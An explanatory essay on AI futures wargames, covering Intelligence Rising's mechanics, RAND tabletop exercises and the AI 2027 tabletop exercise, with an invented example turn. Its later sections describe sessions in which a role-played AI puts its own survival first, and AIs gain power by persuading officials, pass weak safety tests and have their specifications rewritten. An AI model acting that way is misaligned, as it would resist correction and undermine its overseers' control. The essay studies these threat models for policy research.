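# Wargames and red-team reviews of AI futures: how they are run and which failures recur

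## What is an AI futures wargame, and what can it add to a forecast?

In an AI futures wargame, people take the roles of governments, AI companies and sometimes AI systems, and play against one another through months or years of simulated AI development. Think tanks, universities, forecasters and officials run these games to learn how powerful actors might behave as the technology advances. Related exercises include crisis discussions among officials and reviews in which critics attack a written forecast or plan step by step.

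The essay *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes one game from a participant's point of view. A dozen people sit around a conference table. Two of them play the US President and his Chief of Staff, and the writer plays a rogue AI. Another player represents the entire "AI safety ecosystem", the researchers and organisations trying to make AI safe, as a single character. The game follows the timeline in AI 2027, a report that a team of forecasters published in April 2025. In that scenario, AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The players accept that pace for the length of the game and decide how their characters respond.

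### The basic terms

A timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach a stated capability, usually as a probability distribution. For example, a forecaster might give artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work) a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2028 and a 50 per cent chance by 2035. AI 2027 is a scenario, which is a concrete, dated story of one way the future could go. It follows a single path in order to describe it in detail, and a scenario's path need not be the most likely one.

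In a wargame, people take the roles of rival actors, and their decisions change what happens next. *Adaptive Engagement for Undergoverned Spaces* (Frank and Bartels, 2022) cites the US Defense Department's definition, which also centres on people who "make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". A tabletop exercise (TTX) is a discussion, usually lasting hours, in which players respond to an unfolding situation. The research organisation RAND runs a series of TTXs called Day After AGI. Participants play the President's senior security advisers, weigh options that their staffs present, and recommend one. Practitioners often use "crisis simulation", "serious game" and "tabletop" for the same kind of event.

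The facilitator runs the exercise, narrates events and often adjudicates, which means deciding what the players' actions achieve. Adjudication can rest on judgement, fixed rules, dice or a mixture. In the early AI games described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020), players could attempt anything they had time for, so the results depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of how the world works. The organisers also introduce new information during play, called an inject, such as a report in the second hour that a foreign government has copied the leading company's model.

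A red team is a group assigned to find ways a plan, forecast or scenario could fail. Military gamers also use the phrase for the players on the enemy's side, who try to win the game rather than find flaws in an argument. Elizabeth Bartels (2016) uses it in this sense in *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, with a "blue" team for friendly forces.

### What a trend line leaves out

Many forecasters predict AI timelines by fitting a curve to some index of capability over time and reading off the date when the curve crosses a threshold. This assumes that the people who fund, regulate and compete over the technology will keep behaving roughly as they did while the data accumulated. That assumption weakens if AI becomes as important as the curve implies. A president might take control of the leading company, a chief executive might withhold a model from sale, or a rival state might steal the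 model or sabotage the data centre where it runs. Each of these would speed up or slow down AI progress.

Players in the games of Avin and colleagues taxed technology companies or broke them up, poached researchers, spied on competitors and interfered with the supply of AI hardware. In a later version, such moves affected the speed of research. Players rolled one die for each unit of "talent" they put into a project, so an organisation that lost researchers to a rival had fewer dice to roll.

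Why play this out, when an expert could simply think it through? Avin and colleagues borrow five conditions from earlier writers on role-play:

- the outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several actors;
- nobody knows the full list of options open to them;
- many complex organisations may have to work together;
- people expect large changes;
- the decision-makers are in conflict.

AI policy plausibly meets all five. One person alone has to imagine how every side would respond to the others' moves, and tends to fall back on a linear story. Avin and colleagues also cite experiments in which groups playing the parties to a conflict predicted the real decisions better than individuals who only imagined themselves in the parties' place. However, AI games explore futures with no known outcome to check against.

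Other sources of evidence about AI futures are limited. *Experimental wargames to address the complexity-scarcity GAP* argues that national security situations in general are too complex to model from first principles and have too few historical precedents for statistical analysis. Convergence Analysis, a research group working on AI risk, makes a similar point about forecasting. Forecasters like to start from a base rate, the frequency of an event in similar past cases, but there are no such cases for a society's first encounter with transformative AI. The group cites an analysis of a 2019 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which predictions about AI progress only narrowly beat chance. A separate analysis of other AI questions rated Metaculus more favourably but agreed that questions about AI tend to be harder than most. In a later tournament on existential risks, AI experts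 and practised forecasters debated for months, but their estimates did not converge.

A wargame does little to fix that weakness. The players at the conference table took their dates from AI 2027, and in the free-form games the facilitator decided how fast the technology moved. If the dates are wrong by ten years, the players' reactions may still be informative, but as reactions to a pace of progress that didn't occur. A game can therefore support only a conditional claim about how people in these roles tended to act, given progress at a particular speed.

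Forecasts can also provoke reactions outside the game that change the outcome. Gartenstein-Ross and Urban (2023), in *Utopia or Oblivion?*, discuss reported Pentagon wargames in which a Chinese invasion of Taiwan succeeded. They argue that if China later invaded and failed, this would not show that the games were bad, because news of the result might have led Taiwan and its allies to fix the weaknesses. An AI forecast alarming enough to change policy is harder to score afterwards for the same reason.

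### From Prussia to the first AI games

Avin and colleagues date the first modern wargames to Prussia in the late 18th century, and the Prussian army trained with them in the 19th. Between the world wars, the US Naval War College repeatedly played games of naval conflict, and advocates of gaming credit these with shaping the tactics of the Pacific war. By the 1950s, American analysts were running "political-military" games, in which players made diplomatic and economic decisions as well as moving forces.

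Written scenarios have a separate origin. At RAND in the 1950s, the strategist Herman Kahn wrote detailed accounts of how a nuclear war might start and what might follow, so that planners could reason about events nobody had lived through. The oil company Shell brought the method into business. In the early 1970s its planners, led by Pierre Wack, gave managers scenarios in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and the price jumped. When Arab producers cut exports in October 1973, Shell's managers had already thought through such a shock, and this preparation had not required a forecast of the month.

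AI strategy role-plays began at Oxford and Cambridge in 2017. Over roughly two years, Avin and colleagues held more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 participants. A typical game had four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. Players negotiated, then chose secret and public actions, and the facilitator announced the new state of the world. Afterwards, the facilitator revealed what had stayed hidden, and the players said which developments had surprised them and which rulings they disputed. The organisers relied on this debrief to expose the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

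One such game, with three people playing the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent and a population kept mostly content by a universal basic income. Newspapers were reporting that someone had built AGI, and sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. China was preparing to found a small city on Mars. The unemployment figure has almost no evidential value as a forecast, because the facilitator decided how the players' actions affected the world. Bartels's rule of thumb for sponsors is that a wargame is the wrong tool if the answer they want is a number. It would be more useful to record the choices that led the three presidents to a world with AGI and no agreement on whether it was safe.

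The free-form games covered so many subjects that their organisers found it hard to see patterns across them. So they built a version with fixed roles and rules, which developed into Intelligence Rising, a game in which states and AI companies compete.

### Four purposes, and why they matter for conclusions

Bartels, who designs games at RAND, divided policy games by purpose in her 2020 doctoral dissertation, *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis*. Her scheme is useful because two games can look alike to their players and still support different claims.

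Some games explore a system by drawing out what knowledgeable people believe about a problem and how its parts connect. In the "Robot Insurgency" exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, four groups, each acting as a committee of the National Security Council, faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The organisers then compiled the issues, responses and government capabilities that the groups had in common. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) did similar work on six runs of another scenario in the series, "Two Moonshots". A concern that several groups raise independently deserves more attention than one raised by a single group, but it still shows only what the participants thought mattered.

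Comparing conditions takes more discipline, because the organisers must change one feature, hold the rest steady and see whether decisions change. Avin and colleagues varied the roles and organisations between their free-form games, but too much else varied with them for a clean comparison. Organisers could instead give ten groups the same rogue-AI attack, tell five that the agents came from a Chinese laboratory and five that they came from an American one, and compare the groups' advice to the President. In an experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck, people given the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on their assigned role. An organiser who rewrites a role sheet between runs may therefore change players' behaviour in ways unrelated to the question under study.

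Sponsors can also use games to look for new options. For this purpose, Avin and colleagues told players that about one action in ten should be one they thought the real actor had only a 10 per cent chance of taking. If players always chose the most likely move, the game would leave out the unlikely moves that real governments and companies sometimes make. Bartels advises sponsors to run such exploratory games early, while a decision is still open, and to treat the results as hypotheses for later study.

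The remaining purpose is to evaluate performance. Suppose a government has a written procedure for shutting down data centres during an AI-driven attack. Players would apply it in a fast-moving simulated crisis, and observers would judge the result against a standard set in advance, such as containment within six hours. The game has to allow the plan to fail. Bartels calls a loss by the friendly side a sign of a fair game, provided that all sides' resources rest on the same assumptions. A single failure can expose a route to disaster that the planners missed. If the plan succeeds, that shows little more than that this opponent didn't find such a route in that game.

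Unlike all of these, a teaching game is meant to change the players' understanding, and its rules reflect the designer's view of the subject. The game designer Volko Ruhnke considers this a strength of manual board games, because no computer code is hidden from the players and they can examine an expert's model, operate it and compare it with their own. But if the rules reward racing, players will race, and their behaviour then shows only that they understood the rules. In an essay on military education, Bartels warns of a further risk with open-ended role-plays, which can leave students firmly convinced of things that are false.

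An analytic game treats the players' choices as data, so it needs records, a published account of the design and enough runs to tell a pattern from an accident. RAND's *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* describes the complaint that free-form games can't be replicated, and the opposite complaint that rigid games allow only the possibilities their designers included. Many AI games aim both to teach and to produce findings. An organiser's report that participants left more worried about AI is good evidence of how the game worked as a lesson, but very weak evidence about AI.

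### Preparing for many futures or attacking one plan

Scenario planning tests a strategy against several plausible futures without first predicting which one will happen. Convergence Analysis, for example, combines three timelines (business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, AGI in about 5) with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. A planner can then check whether the strategy still works in each of the nine resulting scenarios. The combinations matter because the factors interact. Most people worried about AI would prefer AGI to arrive later, but an earlier arrival might be better if safety turned out to be easy.

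The number of scenarios grows quickly as factors are added. Hua and Belfield studied European competition law using factors that combine into 486 scenarios, and ended up assessing most of the factors one at a time. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 factors with 15,116,544 combinations, then used a survey of experts and a computer method to reduce them to four representative stories. That made the problem manageable, but it brought back the expert forecasts whose unreliability had been a reason for scenario planning.

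A red-team review starts from one forecast or plan and looks for the step that would fail. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), by the AI 2027 team, describes one form of this called scenario scrutiny, in which reviewers write a plausible story where a proposal makes the world better and see where the story runs into difficulty.

Suppose someone proposes that the United States halt the training of more powerful models once an AI system can carry out a major cyberattack unaided. A scenario planner would ask whether the rule still helps if that happens in two years or in fifteen, and if one company leads or six do. A red team would examine the halt itself, asking who runs the test, what happens if the company disputes the result, how long the President takes to decide, and what China does in the following month. The red team has to answer that last question itself. In a wargame, someone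 playing China answers it, and that player wants China to win and has not read the plan.

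## How is a game between rival states and AI companies played?

In Intelligence Rising, two governments and two technology companies compete to develop advanced AI. In the version that the designers present to new players, the teams are the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and China's Tencent. Between four and twelve people usually play, for about four hours. Each turn represents two years, and a game often covers 10 to 14 years of simulated time, according to the game's project page at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

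The designers built the game mainly for teaching. The most advanced AI in the game is radically transformative AI (RTAI), with effects comparable to those of farming or the steam engine. One aim CSER lists is to make RTAI feel more plausible to its audiences, especially policy staff in governments and companies. The rules therefore have to make RTAI reachable within one afternoon, which matters when interpreting what happens in play.

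### What each team controls

Each team has separate scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget. Players use soft power to influence public opinion, attract researchers and pass laws. They use hard power for military action, and cyber power to hack rivals or defend themselves. A team can spend its budget to raise its other scores or to hire. It also has units of AI "talent", which represent its researchers.

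In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and assigns all its talent to research. The policy actions are free-form, so a player can try to break up a company, blockade an island or found an international agency. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the result of the two-action limit as an "attention economy". An American team facing a banking crisis, a conflict over Taiwan and an alarming new AI model has to neglect one of them for two years.

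According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the Intelligence Rising designers' slides for players, at least one of the two actions must be public. The other can be secret, and so can research. Teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator works out all the results together and reports the secret ones privately. If a company secretly starts building AGI, a government cannot react until the next turn, when the company has already been working on it for two years.

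To resolve an action, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice. Each 5 or 6 is a success, so each die has a one in three chance of succeeding. If one success is enough, the chance of succeeding with *n* dice is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which gives 33 per cent for one die, 56 per cent for two, 70 per cent for three and 80 per cent for four. Each extra die helps less than the one before, and no amount of power guarantees a result. The slides don't specify how many dice an action earns or how many successes it needs, so a good deal depends on how difficult the facilitator thinks the action is.

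### The technology tree

Research follows a technology tree, a chart in which players must complete earlier technologies before they can attempt later ones. The current tree has four levels and two lanes. One lane covers AI that works with language and models the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. At the top level, teams can build either AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues its own goals, or Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of specialised systems that together do the same range of work.

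Completing a technology unlocks cards that change a team's scores. In the examples on the slides, a research paper on a "General Language Model" adds one unit of talent, the product "Prompt Continuation" adds one to the budget, and the capability "Automated Propaganda" adds one to soft power. Because a team rolls one die for each unit of talent, an early research success makes the next one more likely. A company that develops only products will have money but may fall behind in the race to the top of the tree.

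The designers chose talent as the scarce resource in 2019, when leading researchers were gathering at the AI company DeepMind and attracting others. Gruetzemacher and colleagues now regard computing power as a dominant reason why a few firms stay ahead. The game has no separate score for chips, so if a player proposes an export ban as a policy action, the facilitator has to decide how much research the other side loses.

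New applications can also bring "concerns", harms that the designers have written in advance and that players can reduce through policy. Unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight, the companies will get ahead of them and leave them to deal with the consequences. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this is deliberate. When a government falls behind in play, the informative question is therefore how far it could have avoided this with the options it had.

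### Winning, losing and the safety roll

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, describes a score for global stability that starts at 7 out of 10. If the score falls to 0, everyone loses. The game also has a rule for elections and a check for defection, which is when someone breaks an agreement while others keep it.

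A team can win by gaining a lead of 3 over the next highest team in hard power, soft power, cyber power or budget, and keeping it for a full turn, which gives the others one turn to catch up or attack. A team can also win by safely developing AGI or Comprehensive AI Services. If the technology isn't safe enough, everyone loses, including teams that had no part in building it.

A final dice roll settles whether the AI is safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators have differed in how they judge the degree of safety. A game that ends with safe AGI therefore provides no evidence about how hard it is to make AGI safe. The informative part comes before the roll, when players decide how much risk to accept and whether to spend talent on reducing it.

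The slides list two ways to win, both for a single team. A treaty under which nobody builds AGI may keep everyone in the story alive, but it doesn't count as a win. Players can still choose it, since they are also asked to act as their characters would. How much the score matters therefore depends on the players.

### An invented turn

The turn that follows is invented. The published rules supply the four teams, the limit of two actions, the research dice, the target of 5 or 6, and the conditions for winning and losing. The starting scores and the rolls are made up. A dagger (†) marks a modifier or ruling that the published rules do not give, and one success is enough throughout.†

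It is the fifth turn, covering years nine and ten. Global stability has fallen from 7 to 4. Alphabet has completed level 3 in both lanes, and the next step is the basic research that opens level 4. All the teams can see these scores:†

| Team | Soft power | Hard power | Cyber power | Budget | AI talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| China | 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
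| Alphabet | 5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Tencent | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

During negotiation, the United States proposes that nobody begin level 4 research until inspectors from both governments have approved it. China agrees, provided that the Americans publish their safety research. Both companies promise to comply. Alphabet's players, alone in a corner, decide that Tencent will cheat and that they had better start first. Each team then commits to its moves:

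| Team | Public action | Secret action | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Sign the inspection agreement | Spy on Tencent's laboratories | 2 talent on safety |
| China | Sign the inspection agreement | Steal Alphabet's newest model | 2 talent on safety |
| Alphabet | Raise pay to attract researchers | Tighten computer security | 1 talent on safety; 4 on level 4, in secret |
| Tencent | Retrain workers whom its products displaced | Recruit Alphabet's researchers | 3 talent on a new product |

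The facilitator first accepts the agreement without a roll,† since both governments want it, and raises global stability by 1.† She then gives the American spies three dice,† which come up 2, 4 and 6. The 6 is a success, so the American players learn that Tencent is keeping its promise, though they were watching the wrong company.

China's hackers would have had four dice,† but Alphabet spent one of its two actions on security, so the facilitator takes one away.† The remaining dice show 1, 3 and 5, and the theft succeeds. Alphabet's precaution had lowered the chance of that from 80 to 70 per cent. The facilitator rules that studying the stolen model raises China's cyber power from 7 to 8.†

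Tencent's retraining scheme gets two dice,† which show 3 and 5. It succeeds and removes a concern about unemployment that would have lowered stability by one point.† The two recruitment attempts also get two dice each,† and both fail.

The rules fix the number of dice for research. Alphabet's four secret units of talent give it an 80 per cent chance of success. It rolls 2, 3, 5 and 6, which opens Level 4. Alphabet also succeeds with its single die on safety, and the Americans succeed with one of their two. China's safety research and Tencent's product both fail.

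Alphabet marked its work secret, but the new inspectors would be looking for exactly this kind of work, so the facilitator gives them one die† to detect it. The facilitator rolls a 3, and the inspectors find nothing. Stability ends the turn at 5, and the public announcement describes a successful treaty.

China's cyber power is 8, which is 3 more than the next highest score of 5. If nobody closes the gap, China wins at the end of turn six, and this result needs no judgement.

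Suppose that in turn six the other teams fail to do so, and Alphabet puts all five units of talent into AGI, which gives it an 87 per cent chance of success. The facilitator counts the two successes in safety research and rules that a roll of 1 to 4 on a ten-sided die is safe.† She also resolves research before checking China's lead.† Alphabet then has a 35 per cent chance of winning. There is a 52 per cent chance that everyone loses, and a 13 per cent chance that the research fails and China wins.

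If Alphabet holds back, China wins for certain. A player who cares only about winning should therefore go ahead, even if the chance of safe AGI were 1 per cent. A player who thinks a disaster for everyone is much worse than a Chinese victory should hold back. Under the same rules and odds, a company can act recklessly or cautiously, depending on whether its players treat a shared catastrophe as worse than losing the game.

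The facilitator's rulings affected this outcome at least as much as the dice did. If the facilitator had given the hackers one die instead of three, China's chance of stealing the model would have been 33 per cent. Two dice for the inspectors would have given them a better-than-even chance of exposing Alphabet, and the treaty might have collapsed in public. Very large wargames often use a separate group of adjudicators, called a white cell, so that such rulings don't rest on one person. In Intelligence Rising, one facilitator can run the whole exercise, and must also narrate the story and track what each team knows.

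### From free-form play to the policy tree

The game, Intelligence Rising, grew out of an AI strategy role-play that Shahar Avin of CSER tried in July 2017 with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. By CSER's account, the role-play did not end well. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of ways to study the future of AI, identified role-play as an important method and led directly to the game's development.

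Until mid-2019, the game was entirely free-form. Players acted as health officials, weapons manufacturers, campaigners or the United Nations, and could invent details of the world as they went. A single game often touched on five or more subjects, such as espionage, unemployment, social robots and new religious or political movements. The games showed how many kinds of institution AI might involve.

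In September 2019 a five-day workshop in Oxford produced the first full tabletop version. It had eight characters: a head of state and a defence chief for each country, and a chief executive and a head of the AI laboratory for each company. Because the supply of talent was fixed, players faced clear choices that free-form play had left vague. Companies had to choose between risky basic research and a product that would earn money now, and between publishing a result and keeping it secret. Governments had to decide whether to pay for the damage their own companies caused.

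As the number of AI capabilities on the tree grew, players struggled to choose among them. Some picked at random, some took the first acceptable option, and others aimed for one distant technology and ignored the rest. Avin and colleagues thought that this was partly due to the rules, but that real decision-makers might face a similar overload if AI sped up AI research. Some players avoided choosing from the tree by proposing products that were not on it or founding new organisations.

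After a second workshop in February 2020, the team moved the game online because of the pandemic and began testing that version in April. Players used Google Slides for the game materials and Discord to talk. The designers reduced the tree to its two lanes, which left fewer routes to compare, and added the concerns and the formal conditions for winning and losing. Every game could now end with a clear result, such as one team winning or everyone losing, and facilitators could trace a harm from the product that caused it to the policy that addressed it.

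When the game was played online, negotiations took place in parallel video calls and private messages, so facilitators found it harder to follow the whole story. When in-person games resumed in 2022, players paid more attention and tended to propose more creative actions, often after arguing with their teammates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that these differences did not directly affect the stories that emerged. They kept the digital materials for in-person games, where players read them on laptops and phones. Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity set up in 2022, now oversees the game, which has five versions, including an educational board game and a free-form role-play for large groups.

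In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", drawing on the growing research into how to govern the most advanced AI. Earlier versions had structured the technology but left players to come up with government policies themselves. A team playing the United States could fail to regulate AI because its members thought regulation unwise, or because nobody at the table had heard of a suitable policy. Giving every team the same set of policies should make these two reasons easier to tell apart. However, the study of 43 games excludes all games with the policy tree, so its results don't show whether players govern better when they know more policy options.

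By March 2025, teams could play as newer rivals such as OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and organisers could add another company if enough people came, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. A full game took four to five hours and an abbreviated one about three. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, told Axios that his team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten the game and that "it just doesn't work". He also hoped to run it in Washington for members of the Trump administration.

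The documentary *Intelligence Rising*, which premiered at the Copenhagen festival CPH:DOX in March 2026, also shows a wargame about AI. The festival's listing, CPH:DOX's *Intelligence Rising* (2026), names the historian Yuval Harari among the participants, alongside leaders from the European Union, China and the United States. British Council's *Intelligence Rising* (2026) credits the wargame to Marc Warner, the founder of the British AI company Faculty. The role-play looks a decade ahead and covers pandemics, drone warfare and mass unemployment as well as AGI, according to DOK.fest München's *Intelligence Rising* (2026). The film shares its title with the Cambridge game, and the two games cover a similar time span, but none of these descriptions connects Warner's wargame with the Cambridge game's rules, so the events in the film should not count as another result from the Cambridge game.

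### A deliberately fast clock

The technology tree moved most of the control over the pace of AI progress from the facilitator to the rules. In a game that covers all four levels in 10 to 14 years, each level takes an average of two and a half to three and a half years.

Players have some influence over how fast AI advances. They can move talent from products to research, poach a rival's staff, or agree not to pursue a level. But the designers decide how many levels separate today's AI from AGI, how often a die roll succeeds, and how many years a turn represents. The players' choices therefore could not reveal that the real distance was twelve levels, or that one level would take thirty years.

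Avin and colleagues listed the "sped-up timeline" as a limitation in 2020, noting that experts disagreed widely about when transformative AI would arrive. They accepted it for several reasons. Players can't realistically act out the politics of 2050 or 2100, so the technology has to arrive while today's institutions are still recognisable. Large and uncertain changes also suit role-play and make the game more exciting. Finally, if such AI did arrive within a few decades, leaders would need to have prepared for it. The facilitators explained the timeline's bias to players in every debrief.

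Advances came sooner in the game than in the designers' own median estimates, the dates by which they thought each advance was as likely as not to have happened. In 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the game's pace had been more accurate than those estimates, which had been too slow. The game's dates were therefore not a good reason to dismiss it as science fiction, as a critic might have done in 2020.

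The comparison is weak evidence that the game can predict AI progress, because the designers set the pace themselves rather than deriving it from play. They chose it partly for drama and partly because a slower pace would have been hard to act out. Also, by 2024 the world had seen generative AI but not RTAI, the top and most important level of the tree, so accuracy on the lower levels cannot confirm how long the last one takes.

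The length of a turn may also affect how players behave. With two-year turns, a government that spends one turn negotiating and another setting up an inspectorate has used four of the ten or so years before AGI. If turns lasted six months and the technology tree advanced at the same rate per year, the government could take sixteen policy actions in those four years instead of four. A treaty that always comes too late in the standard game might then come in time, even though AI had progressed just as fast.

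## How do the authors of AI 2027 play out their own timeline?

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published AI 2027, runs a tabletop exercise in which each half-hour round represents a few months, compared with two years per turn in Intelligence Rising. A session lasts about four hours and works for 8 to 14 people, according to the project's *About Us*, and the project has run more than 30 sessions.

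### The position in April 2027

Play begins at April 2027 in the scenario. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. China has stolen the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can run its own copy. AI is speeding up research on both sides.

The organisers chose April 2027 because it is the last point in the scenario that they consider anywhere near a robust prediction. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme measures. They think governments are unlikely to intervene heavily before a company has automated research engineering, and they doubt that any AI company will soon be secure enough to keep China out. Players have to accept these judgements along with the scenario's technology, so nobody can play a President who takes over the company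 in 2026 or a security team that stops China's theft.

The exercise also seems to give China a better position than the scenario does. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the model Agent-2 from OpenBrain, a fictional American company, in February 2027. OpenBrain builds Agent-3, the superhuman coder, a month later. China learns about its design but has to train its own models from then on. According to the project's summary of the exercise, China starts with a copy of the superhuman coder. A smaller American lead leaves the President and the company less time to spend on safety before China catches up.

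The wargame's roles include the US President, China and the head of the leading AI company, according to *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a call for a developer. Some sessions also have players for Europe and for people working on AI safety.

One person plays the AI systems, and a random draw decides the systems' goals. These may be human values, other goals, or a mixture. The project's forecasters believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as people want (the alignment problem), and the draw represents that uncertainty. Like the safety roll in Intelligence Rising, the draw provides no evidence about how hard alignment is.

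A facilitator from the project guides the story. Outsiders can't work out the odds of an action, though they can for the research rolls in Intelligence Rising. One reader who wanted to help build the online version complained that the public summary had "precious little mechanical information".

Most sessions end with the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every intellectual task. Sometimes the governments fail to act and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in some sessions and not in others. Every session has had cyberattacks, some have had an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a third world war. The cyberattacks are the least surprising of these results, because the players start just after one state has stolen from another's leading company.

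### How AI improves between rounds

The exercise follows the AI 2027 schedule, which the forecasters built around an "AI R&D progress multiplier". The multiplier measures how much AI speeds up the search for better training methods. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress on methods in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 4 in March 2027, 10 in June, and about 50 by September.

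About half of normal AI progress comes from better methods. The other half comes from more computing power, which AI research doesn't speed up in the same way. If the multiplier is *m*, overall progress therefore runs at roughly (*m* + 1)/2 times the normal rate. A multiplier of 10 gives 5.5, which the forecasters round to 5.

They then estimated how long AI would take to move from each milestone to the next:

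| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the intellectual work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research at a level far above the best human researcher | November 2027 |
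| Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task at a level far above the best human | December 2027 |

For each step, AI 2027 estimates how long people would need to improve the software without AI's help, then shortens the estimate to allow for that help. In an invented example, a step that would take people 40 months without AI would take five months if AI made the work eight times faster on average.

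Changing the assumed speed-up can move the final date by years. The forecasters consider it plausible that progress during 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster than they describe. In the table, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder. The same steps would take 45 months at a fifth of the speed, ending in December 2030, and less than two months at five times the speed.

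The players see only the middle case. If a round represents three months, they have about three rounds to change course before the scenario's date for superintelligence. On the slower schedule, they would have about fifteen rounds, enough for a government to try a policy, see it fail and try another.

### Exercises before and after the scenario

AI 2027 draws on exercises, trends, expert feedback and experience of working at OpenAI. The project gives the number of exercises as "approximately 25" in one count and "more than a dozen", with hundreds of participants, in another. The authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started over. Once they had an ending in which the companies race and humanity loses control, they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

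The project says in general terms that the exercises helped its thinking about how AGI might go. Knowing which events in the scenario came from players would be useful, because early games informed the scenario and players in later games start from it. If later players also reach a race between the United States and China, this does not independently confirm that the scenario got the race right.

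*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives a more specific reason for running the exercise, which is to get a scenario in "equilibrium", where every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given what the others do. In the exercise, a player whose country has signed a treaty has a strong incentive to look for ways to cheat.

The method depends on how well people play, and someone with half an hour to play China may miss its best move. Real leaders may also act against their country's interests, as one reader of the essay objected, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. The essay accepts that actors can fail to act in their own interests, but asks writers to state the reason. In a game, that would mean recording why a player didn't make a move, whether because it was a bad idea, because the character wouldn't have made it, or because nobody thought of it.

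### Three sessions

The AI researcher Steven Adler played the rogue AI in a crisis simulation. He described it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, published in June 2025 in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. The organisers expected participants to draw on their experience in fields such as AI and national security. With each round, Adler's character became more capable, including at training its own successors.

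Before anyone negotiated, a dice roll determined the priorities of the AI that Adler played. It wasn't evil, but it would choose its own survival over the good of humanity if it could not have both. Adler noted that his plans were probably worse than anything a real superintelligence would devise, so if the human players beat such an AI, they may have won because of the limits of the person playing it. The facilitator can compensate by letting the AI's plans succeed more often, but then the AI's strength in the game is another of the organisers' assumptions.

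Another participant played in two sessions whose governments differed sharply. One session had a premise close to Plan A, the project's written scenario for a better American response to advanced AI. The US government in that session was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participant expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

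In the other session, called "Optimal China", China was the worried and competent country. It considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The companies, Europe and the people working on AI safety behaved as the players thought they would in reality. Play started about nine months before superintelligence, and the AIs won easily.

The difference came largely from each country's fallback if negotiations failed. When the United States proposes a pause, China's alternative is probably to lose the race, so it will accept almost any agreement that gives it a share of the benefits. When China proposes one, the United States can refuse, probably win the race, and accept some risk that the AI takes over. China had less computing power and international influence, and couldn't persuade even Brazil, an economic partner, to support its counterproposal. China made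 its own AI safer and put all its resources into catching up, but neither gave it anything the United States wanted.

In the fighting, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's stock of AI chips. Taiwan, which makes most new AI chips, became even more important as a result. If half the existing chips are gone, for example, each month's production is twice as large a share of what remains.

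Meanwhile the AI gained influence mostly through persuasion. Every important person relied on AI advisers, and the AIs used disagreements among humans to advance their own goals. In their safety tests, the American companies looked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, so they missed an AI that wanted power but respected some ethical limits. The AIs also wanted to follow the written specification of how they should behave, for which the players used a real OpenAI document, but people under the AI's influence could rewrite it. During a power struggle inside one company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions.

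The participant was unsure whether real AIs would be this persuasive, and the AI's victory depended heavily on that assumption. The assumption is separate from the assumed pace of AI progress, since two groups could agree that superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and still disagree about whether an AI in July could persuade a cabinet to give it more power.

The two sessions suggest that a pause depends more on the leading country wanting it than on a rival wanting it. But each premise had only one recorded run, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more aggressively in the "Optimal China" session by pressing for an agreement early. He wanted to try again. If he is right, that session was not in equilibrium by the project's own definition. A useful next test would start the same China two years before superintelligence. If it still failed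 to get a pause, its weak bargaining position would be a better explanation than its lack of time.

### What the players can change

In AI 2027, China has reason to want an arms control treaty in August 2027, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. The exercise can test this step. If the people playing the President accepted such a treaty in most sessions, that would be a reason to rewrite the step, provided the players resembled the officials who would really decide.

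AI 2027 also assumes that 200,000 copies of Agent-3 would make OpenBrain's progress on training methods four times faster. If the true speedup were twofold, even a hundred sessions would not reveal the error, because each would use the forecasters' number.

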